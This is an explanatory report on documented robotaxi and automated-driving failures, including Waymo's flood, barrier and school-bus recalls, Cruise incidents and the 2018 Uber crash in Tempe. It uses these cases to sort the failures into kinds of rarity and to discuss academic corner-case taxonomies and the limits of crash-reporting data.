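# Kinds of rarity in documented driverless vehicle failures

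## In what ways can a driving situation be rare for a driverless car?

A driverless car steers, accelerates and brakes without a human at the controls. The hardware and software that do the driving together form an automated driving system, or ADS. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash data under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which uses the term for Levels 3 to 5 of the Society of Automotive Engineers' six-level scale of driving automation. A mature system at those levels does all the driving within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed for. Level 2 systems only assist a human, who has to watch the road the whole time.

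Robotaxis are driverless cars that carry passengers for a fare. Waymo, a sister company of Google, reports more than 200 million fully autonomous miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). When a robotaxi fails, its maker tends to describe the situation as rare, and engineers speak of edge cases, corner cases or the long tail. These terms cover quite different problems, which need different repairs. A company can collect pictures of an animal that its cars have never encountered, but more pictures do little for a car whose software ranks two traffic duties in the wrong order.

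### The parts of an automated driving system

The clearest public account of an automated driving system (ADS) at work is an old one, the *Vehicle Automation Report* by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, wrote it after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The report describes how the system handles an object, from first detection to the car's response. A cyclist riding ahead in the same lane can illustrate these steps.

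Perception is the part of the system that detects objects and labels them by type. A lidar unit on the roof measures the distance to surfaces by timing reflections of laser light, with a range of more than 100 metres. Radar does the same with radio waves, out to about 180 metres in a narrow beam. Cameras add detail and colour, including the state of traffic lights. The software combines these readings, identifies the cyclist as a single object and attaches a label. Uber's software had four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist, and "other" for unknown objects.

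Each new detection also adds a position to the object's tracking history, the list of past positions that the software uses to calculate speed and direction. If the cyclist's last two positions are 2.5 metres apart and she took half a second to move between them, she is travelling at 5 metres per second, or about 11 miles per hour.

Prediction estimates where each object will go next. Uber's software first gave each object a goal based on its label. For example, a bicycle in a travel lane was given the goal of moving with the traffic in that lane. The software combined this goal with the object's tracking history to generate several possible paths, which it revised at every new detection. The planner then chose the car's path and speed, starting from a route on a detailed map. If one of the bicycle's predicted paths crossed the car's, the planner slowed the car or moved it over, normally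 without an abrupt change. Cars in driverless service have two further fallbacks. The car can send a request to remote assistance staff, who advise it from a distance. When it cannot or should not continue, it tries to reach a stable, stopped state called the minimal risk condition.

An error early in this chain affects the later steps. If perception had labelled the cyclist "other", Uber's 2018 software would have given her no goal and assumed she would stay where she was. It would have counted her as a possible obstacle only if she was directly in the car's path.

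Current systems blur these steps. Waymo's engineers write that the industry's early collections of specialised modules became unmaintainable at scale, and that the company has moved to fewer, larger models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the design. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time, for quick reactions. A vision-language model, which handles images and text together, runs alongside it. Waymo trained this model using Google's Gemini to interpret unusual scenes. A "world decoder" uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate paths for the car. A separate validation layer checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* calls this a hybrid, and says the vision-language part resembles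 how Tesla and the British developer Wayve describe their own systems.

When a newer system detects a cyclist, its encoder still produces an object with a label, but it also passes embeddings to other parts of the system. Embeddings are long lists of numbers that can carry details no label covers, so a wrong label probably does less damage than it did in 2018. They also make it harder for an outsider to work out which part failed. That is a good reason to sort failures by what was unusual in the scene first, and to consider the software component later.

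### Four kinds of rarity

Documented failures sort into four kinds on this basis.

- A novel object is an object or hazard that the system never learned to recognise, or learned from too few examples. Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, give the example of a bear in the middle of a residential street.
- An unusual configuration consists of familiar objects in a combination, position or motion that the system did not expect. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, recalled software that could mispredict the movement of articulated vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*.
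- Rule ambiguity arises when the car must work out which rule or authority governs. Waymo's cars stopped for school buses and then drove on while the red lights were still flashing, because the software put getting out of the way ahead of staying put, as Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).
- Post-crash behaviour is what the car does from the moment of contact onward. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* concerns Cruise cars that could try to pull over after a collision in which they should have stayed still.

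Novel objects cause trouble at the labelling step because the network may have no class for them. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär et al., 2019) uses a network that assigns each pixel of a camera image to the highest-scoring of 19 classes, including road, sky, person, truck and bicycle. There is no class for bears, so the network assigns a bear's pixels to one of the other classes, and networks of this type tend to be overconfident in their choices. A label such as Uber's "other" removes the forced choice but gives the prediction step very little information.

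In an unusual configuration, the software can label every object correctly and still predict movement wrongly. For example, it may identify an articulated bus as a bus but misjudge how it will move. Rule ambiguity can remain even when the labels and forecasts are correct, because the planner still has to rank one duty above another. But the kinds of rarity don't correspond exactly to the parts of the system. Waymo, for example, traced the school bus failures to a change in how its software predicted what other road users intended. After the change, the software sometimes determined that the car was impeding the bus, and the car moved off.

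Post-crash situations differ somewhat from other rare situations because the car's own collision creates them. Clearing the lane makes sense after two cars have scraped each other, but it can be the worst available choice when the car has hit a person.

### Where the rarity lies

A driving situation may be called rare because it seldom occurs on the road, because it is scarce in the training data, or because a design assumption excludes it. Training data are the recorded or generated driving examples that developers use to build the learned parts of the system. A design assumption is a belief about the world that developers build into the system's structure, so new examples alone do not change it.

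A driving situation can be rare in the everyday sense that it seldom happens on the road. After one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, Cruise estimated that its cars could have had another such collision, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. No human driver can expect to experience an event that rare, but a large fleet would have it repeatedly. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would need about 770 years to cover even 10 million miles, while a fleet that had driven 200 million miles would have had between two and twenty such events. These figures give only a sense of scale, because the estimate is Cruise's own, spans a factor of ten, and applies to Cruise's cars with their old software.

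How rare a situation is in the training data depends on where and when a company collected the data. Breitenstein and colleagues describe a vision system trained only on city streets and then used in the countryside, and another taken from continental Europe through the Channel Tunnel to Britain, where traffic drives on the left. Neither the countryside nor British traffic is rare in the world. Developers can also use simulation to make events that are rare on the road common in the training data. A car cutting across three freeway lanes is uncommon and dangerous to stage, so Waymo creates such scenes in simulation, where the surrounding traffic reacts to the robotaxi. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner, 2022) presents a tool that turns structured descriptions of unusual scenes into simulated ones, with the aim of producing training data.

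The Tempe crash is the plainest case of a design assumption. Uber's 2018 software assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian who was not near a crosswalk. At the NTSB's request, the city of Tempe later counted people on about 500 feet of the same road and recorded 66 pedestrians and 12 bicyclists in 24 hours. There was no sidewalk, and the nearest crosswalks were 380 feet from the crash site in one direction and 2,700 feet in the other. A musical event took place nearby on the day of the count, and the NTSB thought the usual number might be considerably smaller. The count also included people who walked there but never crossed. Even a fraction of 66, however, would mean that pedestrians used that stretch every day. The software could still predict a crossing from a person's observed speed, provided that it kept detecting her and labelling her as a pedestrian. More recordings of people crossing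 between junctions might have made the labels more stable, but would not have supplied the missing goal.

Waymo's school bus failures do not fit any of the three meanings well. A school bus with its stop arm out is an everyday sight, and Waymo's data very likely included them. The features that kept Waymo's cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles had existed for some time. By Waymo's account, the fault appeared only with the software release of August 20, 2025, which went out broadly in mid-September, and the first known event followed on September 22. The old ranking of duties may have been a design assumption that did no visible harm until a change elsewhere in the software exposed it. On that reading, a new failure arose in an ordinary situation, so a fault that a company describes as an edge case may not involve a rare situation.

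### How researchers classify corner cases

Academic work has mostly focused on perception. Bolte and colleagues proposed that a corner case exists when a relevant object, in a relevant location, does something that a modern system cannot predict. An aircraft that suddenly enters the top of the camera image is unpredictable but does not qualify, because it has no bearing on the driving. Neither does a pedestrian who behaves erratically a long way off. They also separated novelties, which the training data did not contain, from anomalies, which depart from normal behaviour. For a system with limited training data, many normal events will be novelties.

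Breitenstein and colleagues sorted corner cases into five levels by how hard they are to detect in theory. The table lists the levels from easiest to hardest, each with examples from their paper and the closest of the four kinds defined above.

| Level | What departs from the expected | Examples | Closest kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | The image itself | Low sun blinds the camera; a leaf lands on the windshield | None |
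| Domain | The look of the whole scene | Heavy snow; traffic on the left | None; usually scarce training data |
| Object | A single thing | A bear; a person with a wheeled walking frame | Novel object |
| Scene | The place or number of known things | A fallen tree; a demonstration | Unusual configuration |
| Scenario | A sequence of events over time | A person steps out from behind a trailer; a driver ignores a stop sign | Mostly unusual configuration |

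The object and scene levels match two of the kinds of rarity well. Traffic rules appear in the examples, but only as things for the camera to detect. In one scene-level example, a construction site has added many extra signs to the usual ones at a crossroads. Breitenstein and colleagues treat this as an unusual quantity of known objects, but a planner must also work out which signs to obey. In another example, a driver ignores a stop sign, but the rule itself is clear. British traffic is placed at the domain level with snow and rain, although a car leaving the Channel Tunnel faces different laws as well as different surroundings.

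Events after a crash are missing too. Heidecker and colleagues later extended the five levels to lidar and radar and grouped them into sensor, content and temporal layers. In the resulting scheme, which Bogdoll and colleagues reproduce, the temporal examples include "person breaks traffic rule" and "car accident". The accident is one that the sensors observe, and the scheme has no place for the car's own conduct after a collision. Breitenstein and colleagues restricted themselves to cameras and wanted to help engineers detect strange images, both as a warning in the car and as a way to pick useful training examples from large recordings, so it would be unfair to call the omission a mistake. The problem arises when people assume that a list of things that are hard to see covers everything that can go wrong.

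Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object to the levels for a different reason. They argue that lists of examples reflect what humans find difficult and ignore what a given dataset contains. They point to an earlier scheme that counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the existing Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. Breitenstein and colleagues also list a rush-hour jam.

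Schmidt and colleagues define a corner case relative to the training data instead. Let *x* be what the sensor records of a scene, *y* the correct label for it, and *P* the distribution of the labelled examples that the developer used for training. A new pair is a corner case if and only if

*P*(*x*, *y*) ≈ 0,

or in words, if the training data hold next to nothing like it. Two types follow. In a semantic corner case the label is absent from training, so *P*(*y*) ≈ 0, and the affected patch of the image is unfamiliar while the image as a whole is not. An airplane on an otherwise normal street would qualify for a system that had learned only from Cityscapes, a public collection of street images that contains no airplanes. In a co-variate corner case the labels are familiar, so *P*(*y*) > 0, but the whole image is unlike anything in training, so *P*(*x*) ≈ 0. Fog over a known type of street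 is the standard example.

Almost no two street photographs match pixel for pixel, so judging that a situation has "next to nothing like it" requires a measure of similarity. Schmidt and colleagues estimate similarity from distances between examples, or from fitted statistical distributions, in a network's internal representation, so rarity depends partly on the network. Similarly, they point out that a familiar object in an odd place is a corner case for a model that has learned to expect objects in certain locations, but not for one that ignores location.

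This definition precisely describes scarcity in the training data, but it covers only that. A condition stops being a corner case once the developer adds data for it. The definition therefore excludes failures in well-represented situations, such as Waymo's failures with school buses, which were very likely well represented in its data. It also applies to only one sensor sample at a time. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge, such as slowing down near parked cars because a child might appear, is not contained in any single image, and they leave time to future work. A car that has just hit someone has to remember the last few seconds and choose an action, and the definition covers neither.

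### Assigning a mixed case

Real failures often combine several kinds of rarity. A workable test is to change one feature of the scene at a time and ask which change would have prevented the failure. The case involved a novel object if the car would have responded safely to a familiar object of the same size, in the same place and with the same motion. It was an unusual configuration if the car would have responded safely to the same objects in their usual arrangement. It was rule ambiguity if the car would have acted correctly with only one duty to observe, and post-crash behaviour if the car drove properly up to the contact and failed only afterwards. If either of two changes would have been enough, the case belongs to both kinds.

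This test fairly clearly traces the school bus failures to a conflict between two duties, staying stopped for the bus and not impeding it. If the bus were a parked delivery van, there would be no stop arm to wait for, and the car could acceptably drive on. If the car had no duty to avoid impeding the bus, it would stay where it was, by Waymo's explanation. No human driver would have found the law ambiguous here, so the ambiguity was in how the software handled the rules, not in the rules. Waymo's remedy is consistent with this diagnosis, since the new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing.

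Floods are harder to classify. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and continued at reduced speed. It would presumably have stopped for a solid barrier, which suggests that the system had only partly learned this hazard. But it did detect the water, and Waymo limits the defect to higher-speed roads, where the car "may slow but not stop", so a lower speed limit might also have prevented the failure. This suggests that the problem lay in the car's response at least as much as in its recognition of the hazard. As an interim remedy, Waymo changed neither but kept its cars away from places and weather in which they might meet a flooded higher-speed road.

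In some cases only the company can run the test. Waymo recalled its freeway-capable cars in 2026 because they could enter construction zones at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards "and/or" did not recognise the zone. Separating the two causes would mean replaying each event with the other hazard removed, and then again with the zone marked beyond doubt. That requires the car's recordings and the exact software version, which Waymo holds. Assigning a published case to a kind of rarity therefore means judging the most likely result of a test that outsiders cannot run.

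The same procedure can be applied to the software to find out why it failed. If retraining on more examples of the scene would have prevented the failure, the scene was scarce in the training data. If someone had to rewrite a priority or add a missing goal, a design assumption was at fault.

### The records and their biases

Most of the evidence comes from crash investigations, recall filings, and the crash reports that NHTSA requires from companies. All three depend heavily on the companies.

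NTSB investigations are the most detailed. For the Tempe crash, the agency published a timeline of the software's labels and predicted paths, in places at intervals of a tenth of a second. Uber supplied the data and played it back for the investigators, and the chief of staff of its self-driving unit sat in the group that wrote the automation report, together with an adviser from Volvo. This is the only realistic way to get such detail, but the company under investigation is then also explaining its own software. The official cause can mislead a reader interested in the mechanism. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the human operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor, and describes the software's trouble with the pedestrian in the technical pages.

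Recall filings are more numerous and much shorter. In a software recall, a company formally reports a safety defect to NHTSA and usually repairs it with an update. The company writes the text. The form has a field for describing the cause, but Waymo left it blank in its filings on school buses, floods and construction zones, and the two Cruise filings have only "NR" there. Readers learn about causes from the description of the defect and, in Waymo's case, a dated chronology. NHTSA checks the filings for completeness. It told Waymo that the flood filing lacked a description of the remedy and required an amended version. But it often relies on the company's words for the substance. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) placed the post-crash fault of 950 vehicles in a "collision detection subsystem", and NHTSA quoted Cruise's account of that subsystem in the summary of its own investigation.

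Recalls have an advantage over crash data because they can record failures in which nobody was hurt. Waymo found the first school bus event through its own monitoring. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Crash reports under the Standing General Order, in force since 2021, cover the most events but give the least explanation of them. A company must report a crash if its ADS was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash meets the current criteria, which NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* list. The company has five days to report a crash that involves a death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, a tow-away, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Other crashes with property damage go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the driverless car hit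 the other vehicle or object. Before June 2025, companies had to report every ADS crash, so counts before and after that date are not comparable.

Companies have to file crash reports even if they have not verified the information, and several reports can describe the same crash. They do not have to state how many cars they run or how far the cars drive, a limitation NHTSA has warned about since it first released the data. The reports therefore cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, and a count of cases by kind would mainly reflect what companies had to disclose. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative of what happened. These fields would be the most useful for telling a novel object from an unusual configuration.

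The largest gap concerns failures without a crash. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine may cause serious harm, but the order requires no report if nothing collides. The public learns of such incidents from fire departments, police, bystanders and journalists, so the count depends on whether someone saw and reported them. By July 2026 they were frequent enough that the head of NHTSA spoke of a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles and told the companies to deal with it quickly, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Crash data probably understate rule ambiguity more than any other kind of rarity, since a car that misreads an officer's signal or stops in the wrong place will often hit nothing.

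## Which failures involved objects or hazards the car had not learned to recognise?

The documented cases involve ordinary hazards, including flood water, chains, gates, fallen wires and fresh concrete. Human drivers know about these hazards, but a car's sensors often detect them poorly.

### What perception does with an unfamiliar thing

Perception can give an unfamiliar object the nearest label it has, call it unknown, or miss it altogether.

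The forced choice that turns a bear into some other class comes from the arithmetic of the network. A typical classifier gives each class *i* a score *s*ᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

These probabilities add up to 1 and depend only on the differences between the scores. Suppose a network has three classes, truck, person and bicycle, and gives a real truck scores of 12, 10 and 10. The probability of "truck" is about 79 percent. A bear that scores 2, 0 and 0 also gets a probability of about 79 percent for "truck", although it fits none of the classes well.

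A wrong label may do no harm, since a car that mistakes a bear for a person will still slow down. It becomes dangerous when it leads the car to predict the wrong movement, or when the car mistakes an object for something it may drive through, such as steam or a drifting plastic bag.

Missing the object is usually worse, because the prediction step and the planner have nothing to respond to. Many detection networks learn from images in which people have outlined the objects that matter, and they treat everything else as background. If nobody outlined the chains in those images, the network learns to treat chains as background.

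Developers can add an "unknown" label, as Uber did with "other", for anything that looks too different from the training data. It is difficult to decide how different an object must be to get this label. If a car passes 1,000 objects an hour and wrongly flags one in 1,000 as an unknown hazard, it will brake unnecessarily once an hour, and the driver behind may not expect it. If the label is reserved for more unusual objects, the car will miss more real hazards. Models with general knowledge may be able to identify more unfamiliar objects, but the car must still determine whether it can safely drive on.

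### Detecting that something is there

A car can also avoid a solid obstacle without recognising it. The software can divide the space ahead into small cells and mark each cell that reflects the lidar's laser light. It treats a cluster of marked cells above the road and in the car's path as an obstacle, whether the object is a sofa, a bear or a fallen tree, so it needs no training examples of those objects. The method can fail, as when a Waymo car drove into a utility pole, but it works for many unfamiliar objects that are large and solid.

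Lidar does not work well on thin objects because they reflect too little light. If a lidar's rows of laser pulses are 0.2 degrees apart, they land about 14 centimetres apart at 40 metres, so a level chain 2 centimetres thick has roughly a one in seven chance of lying on a row, if we ignore the width of the beams. At 10 metres the rows are 3.5 centimetres apart and the chance is above one half. A sagging chain may cross a row at a few points, but rain, exhaust and insects also produce isolated reflections, and software that filters those out may remove the chain too. In daylight, a camera is more likely than lidar to detect the chain, although a distant chain is only a few pixels thick.

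Water and wet concrete create a different problem because they lie flat, close to the height of the road. No marked cells stand above them, so the lane looks empty. Still water can also reflect laser pulses away from the car, leaving a gap in the measurements. Cameras can often pick out water by its shine, but a thin film of rain shines too. A foot or two of fast-moving water can carry a car away, so the most important measurement is depth, which cameras, lidar and radar do not measure directly.

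A car could estimate the depth of floodwater indirectly. Calm water has a level surface, so if a detailed map shows the road dipping 60 centimetres below the water's edge, the water in the dip is about 60 centimetres deep. A lane that other cars are getting through is also probably shallow enough. Waymo mentions neither method in its filing about flooded roads.

### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected flood water, slowed without stopping, and ended up in Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Waymo has given no cause, but a plausible reason the car didn't stop is that stopping on a fast road for every suspicious wet patch would risk rear-end collisions.

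The flood was foreseeable. Two flash flood warnings were in effect around San Antonio that day, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*, and floodwater had stranded another empty Waymo car in the city earlier the same month. Waymo had also paused its San Francisco service in December 2025 because of a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. So the company already treated flooding as a hazard, and dealt with it partly by keeping its cars off the road.

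The interim remedy took this approach further. On the day of the accident, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain of all 3,791 recalled cars through weather-related controls and map changes, according to its filing with NHTSA. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed on May 6, and NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter of May 11, has the heading "Remedy Not Supplied". It is unclear whether a final remedy has followed.

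Flooding incidents did recur, the first nine days after that letter. On May 20, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (AJC, 2026). Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reported that an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road there and got stuck. Waymo told the Journal-Constitution that it had to recover only one car and that the storm had "temporarily waylaid" a handful of others. It also said that the flooding began before any flash flood advisory went out, although such alerts are only one input to its weather monitoring.

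Rachael Knudsen, an AJC videographer, was in a Waymo car in southwest Atlanta during the storm. She told AJC (2026) that the car got stuck three times, turning a 20-minute commute into two and a half hours. It first pulled over into a flooded church parking lot, and a Waymo agent had to reverse it out. It later drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for five to ten minutes and then got out by itself. Under a bridge, it took the right lane, where the water was deeper, although cars in the left lane were moving more easily.

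This is one passenger's account, without the car's recordings to check it against. If it is accurate, the second stop is hard to reconcile with the recall, which describes a car that slows for water on faster roads but fails to stop. Knudsen's car apparently did not slow at all, so it may not have detected the water, or may have classified it as shallow. At the bridge, the car either lacked or did not use a clue from other traffic.

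The newspaper also asked Waymo how a car would respond to a flood from a burst water main, but Waymo did not answer. Weather controls can't help much in that case, or when a storm develops faster than the warnings, which is how Waymo explained the Atlanta incident.

Waymo cars stopped in front of floodwater in San Francisco on November 18, 2026, when flooding reached three feet in places. On Oak Street, where water was spouting from manholes, a car halted in one of the only passable lanes, and other drivers had to steer into deeper water to get around it. Elsewhere, a passenger spent an hour and a half in a car that pulled over about ten times, and Waymo's support staff needed half an hour to move another car to the right lane. These accounts come from local reports collected in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). The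 Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in a public register of robot incidents, lists another car as disabled at a different junction. Waymo said it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before pausing service at around 11 a.m. The San Francisco Chronicle, quoted by Slashdot, reported that stalled cars were already clogging the streets by then.

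The Oak Street car made roughly the opposite mistake to the one in San Antonio. A car that can detect water but can't judge its depth will make both mistakes, and making it more cautious reduces one but increases the other. Waymo may have made its software more cautious after April. But the recall covered only higher-speed roads, so the cars may always have behaved this way on city streets.

Five days later, Waymo paused its Bay Area service before the next storm arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). City officials had asked everyone to avoid nonessential travel, so a sensible human driver might also have stayed home. But seven months after the accident in San Antonio, Waymo was still relying on keeping its cars away from floods.

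### Gates and chains

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo's cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers at least 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, without injuring anyone. NHTSA opened an evaluation on May 13, 2024, and ten days later asked Waymo about seven of these collisions. In later discussions, Waymo told the agency about nine more. At least one of the nine, on February 28, 2024, had happened before NHTSA asked about the first seven.

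Waymo attributed the collisions to how its software detected or responded to the barriers, so it is unclear whether the cars failed to recognise them at all. Poor detection is a reasonable guess for a chain across a driveway, because chains return little laser light. It is a weaker explanation for a gate, which is usually larger. Gates also move, so a car may approach one that was open when the company mapped the street, or one that starts to close as the car arrives. NHTSA called the barriers "stationary and semi-stationary objects".

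Waymo said it had already identified these collisions through its internal safety processes as an area for improvement, and was working on updates when NHTSA began its examination. It released a software fix on November 7, 2024, and every car had it by December 26. Waymo's safety board decided on the recall more than four months later, on May 1, 2025, to meet the company's reporting obligations. The recall covered 1,212 cars.

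Waymo wrote that the release "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but gave no collision rate for before or after it. The last of the 16 collisions happened on December 11, 2024, in the middle of the rollout, and Waymo did not say whether that car was running an old version or the new one.

Unlike the interim remedy for floods, this repair changed what the cars did around barriers and did not require keeping them away from places with gates. If the improvement was as large as Waymo described, the existing sensors were probably collecting enough information about many of these barriers, but the software was using it poorly. Waymo has not explained whether it retrained the software on more examples of gates and chains or rewrote the response to them, so the recall is weak evidence for the value of more data.

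### Downed wires and wet concrete

An incident in San Francisco in March 2023 comes closer to the popular idea of a strange hazard. After a storm, two empty Cruise cars entered a closed intersection in the Nob Hill neighbourhood. They drove through yellow caution tape and onto fallen lines, ABC7 News reported. One of them snagged an overhead wire and dragged it for the rest of the block. The workers who came for the car had to back it up half a block to release the tension, according to a fire department report quoted in CleanTechnica's *5 Weird Places Robotaxis Are Driving In San Francisco* (2023). The city's transit agency had already cut the power to the lines.

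In the other incident, on August 15, an empty Cruise car entered a construction site on Golden Gate Avenue and drove onto fresh concrete. Its front wheels sank in after a short distance, according to Mihalascu's *Cruise AV Robotaxi Gets Stuck In Wet Concrete In San Francisco* (2023). TaxiPoint's *Autonomous Cruise robotaxi gets stuck in wet cement* (2023) reported that Cruise acknowledged the incident.

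A wire and a patch of wet concrete are both difficult to sense, but people had marked both places. In Nob Hill, the cars went through another set of caution tape and sandwich boards before stopping, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's account in Slashdot's *Driverless Taxis are Causing More 'Disruptions', San Francisco Officials Complain*. Golden Gate Avenue had construction cones, and workers with flags stood at each end of the block, according to Business Insider's *A driverless car in San Francisco drove right into wet concrete* (2023). The cones and flags would have been enough to warn a human driver who did not recognise the wet concrete.

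Changing one feature at a time therefore separates these cases into two kinds of rarity. The wire counts as a novel object because a solid wall in its place would presumably have stopped the car. A correct response to the tape would also have stopped the car, but this case is closer to rule ambiguity because the car had to infer that a strip of plastic overrides an apparently open street. Tape is also thin and flexible, and a car can drive through it without damage, so a system that judges obstacles only by their size and solidity is unlikely to stop for it.

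All of this comes from press reports, photographs and the fire department. Cruise said after the storm that some of its cars had "briefly entered areas with downed trees or power lines" and that some had driven out by themselves, but it did not explain what the software had detected. The software may have missed the tape and the wires, or recognised both and treated them as safe to cross.

### How many of these hazards were new?

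These failures all involved kinds of objects or hazards that people had encountered before. The table gives a rough assessment of each. The last column is partly guesswork, because only the developers know what their training data contained.

| Hazard | How common it is | What makes it difficult | Where the rarity probably lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood water | Rare on any one street, regular for a fleet in several cities | The surface hides the depth | The planned response, and perhaps the training data |
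| Chains | Common at driveways and parking lots | They return little laser light | Scarce or poorly labelled training data |
| Gates | Common | They open and close | Unclear |
| Fallen wires | Uncommon, mostly after storms | They are thin and may hang above the road | Scarce training data |
| Wet concrete | Uncommon, but familiar to any city driver | It looks like a road and lies as flat as one | Scarce training data |

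Chains, wires and water are hard to sense and may also be scarce in the training data, and these two problems are easy to confuse. More examples can teach a network what a chain looks like in a camera image, but they can't add laser reflections that the lidar never received. More examples of floods may help the car recognise them but still not let it measure how deep they are.

None of these cases or the recalls discussed so far clearly involves an object that the developers could not have anticipated. This may be partly because of how incidents are reported to the public. Recall filings describe groups of events, so a phrase such as "other gate-like roadway barriers" could cover some odd objects. A single collision with something bizarre may not lead to a recall and may appear only in a crash report with a confidential narrative. If a car stops safely in front of an unknown object and contacts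 remote assistance, there is normally no public record.

Press coverage has the opposite bias, because it favours bizarre incidents. San Francisco's transit agency counted 96 incidents in March 2023 in which driverless cars disrupted traffic, transit or emergency services, and another 91 in April, according to the Chronicle's account on Slashdot. Few of these probably received as much attention as the car that dragged a wire down the street. A serious collision with an outlandish object on a city street would probably have made the news too. Such cases are scarce, which is fairly good evidence that they are a small share of serious failures in the cities where robotaxis operate. It is much weaker evidence about how often the cars meet unfamiliar objects without doing harm.

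## Why did Uber's test car fail to predict a woman pushing a bicycle?

On the evening of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. She was easier to sense than flood water or a chain. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away, and the software had labels for pedestrians and bicyclists.

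The NTSB's final report shows that the car tracked the woman until the crash but never predicted her path correctly. Early commentary assumed that the car had not detected her. *Enabling Pedestrian Safety using Computer Vision Techniques* (2018), for example, drew on tests of image-recognition programs on Uber's dashboard video and treated the crash as a detection failure. The video is misleading because she appears in it only about two seconds before the impact, whereas radar and lidar do not need street lighting.

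### The last six seconds

Herzberg was walking from the median, on the car's left, towards the right-hand curb. The car was travelling in the right lane at about 45 mph. The table condenses the timeline investigators built from the car's data. The labels after the first row come from the lidar. Each label and path lasted until the next change.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Other events |
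|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | First detection |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still | First lidar detection, no tracking history |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still | New label, no history |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the left lane, or still | History lost at each change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still | New label, no history |
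| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | Other | Still, partly in the car's lane | Car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds; gentle slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | | | Operator turns the wheel |
| 0 | | | Impact at 39 mph |

The car slowed by about 6 mph in the last four seconds before impact, almost entirely for a planned right turn at the next intersection rather than in response to Herzberg.

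At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified her as a stationary object partly in the car's lane and planned to pass her on the right. She was walking from left to right, so the detour led towards where she was heading. Three tenths of a second later, the detour was no longer possible. The software had also changed her classification back to "bicycle" and, because she was now in the car's lane, predicted a path along that lane. It detected an emergency at this point, but it had never predicted that she would cross.

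### How a new label erased the tracking history

When Uber's software changed an object's label, it left the tracking history out of its next prediction and treated the object as new. It changed Herzberg's label at least half a dozen times in four seconds. A single lidar position contains no speed, so the software assumed that she was standing still at every change except the last, when it predicted a path along the car's lane.

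Other tracking software has a similar weakness. A tracker matches detections in a new frame to objects in the previous one. Some trackers match only detections with the same label, so a wrong label can easily interrupt the track, according to *Towards Generalizable Multi-Object Tracking* (2024). *CORT* (2024) gives an example in which the detector briefly mistakes a car for a bus. The car's track then has no matching detection, and the supposed bus starts a new track with no history. In that example, a Kalman filter, a standard method of extrapolating from past motion, maintains the old track through the gap. The NTSB does not describe Uber's software doing this. Tracks can also break for other reasons. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reports that a Cruise robotaxi dropped its track of a pedestrian two seconds before hitting her.

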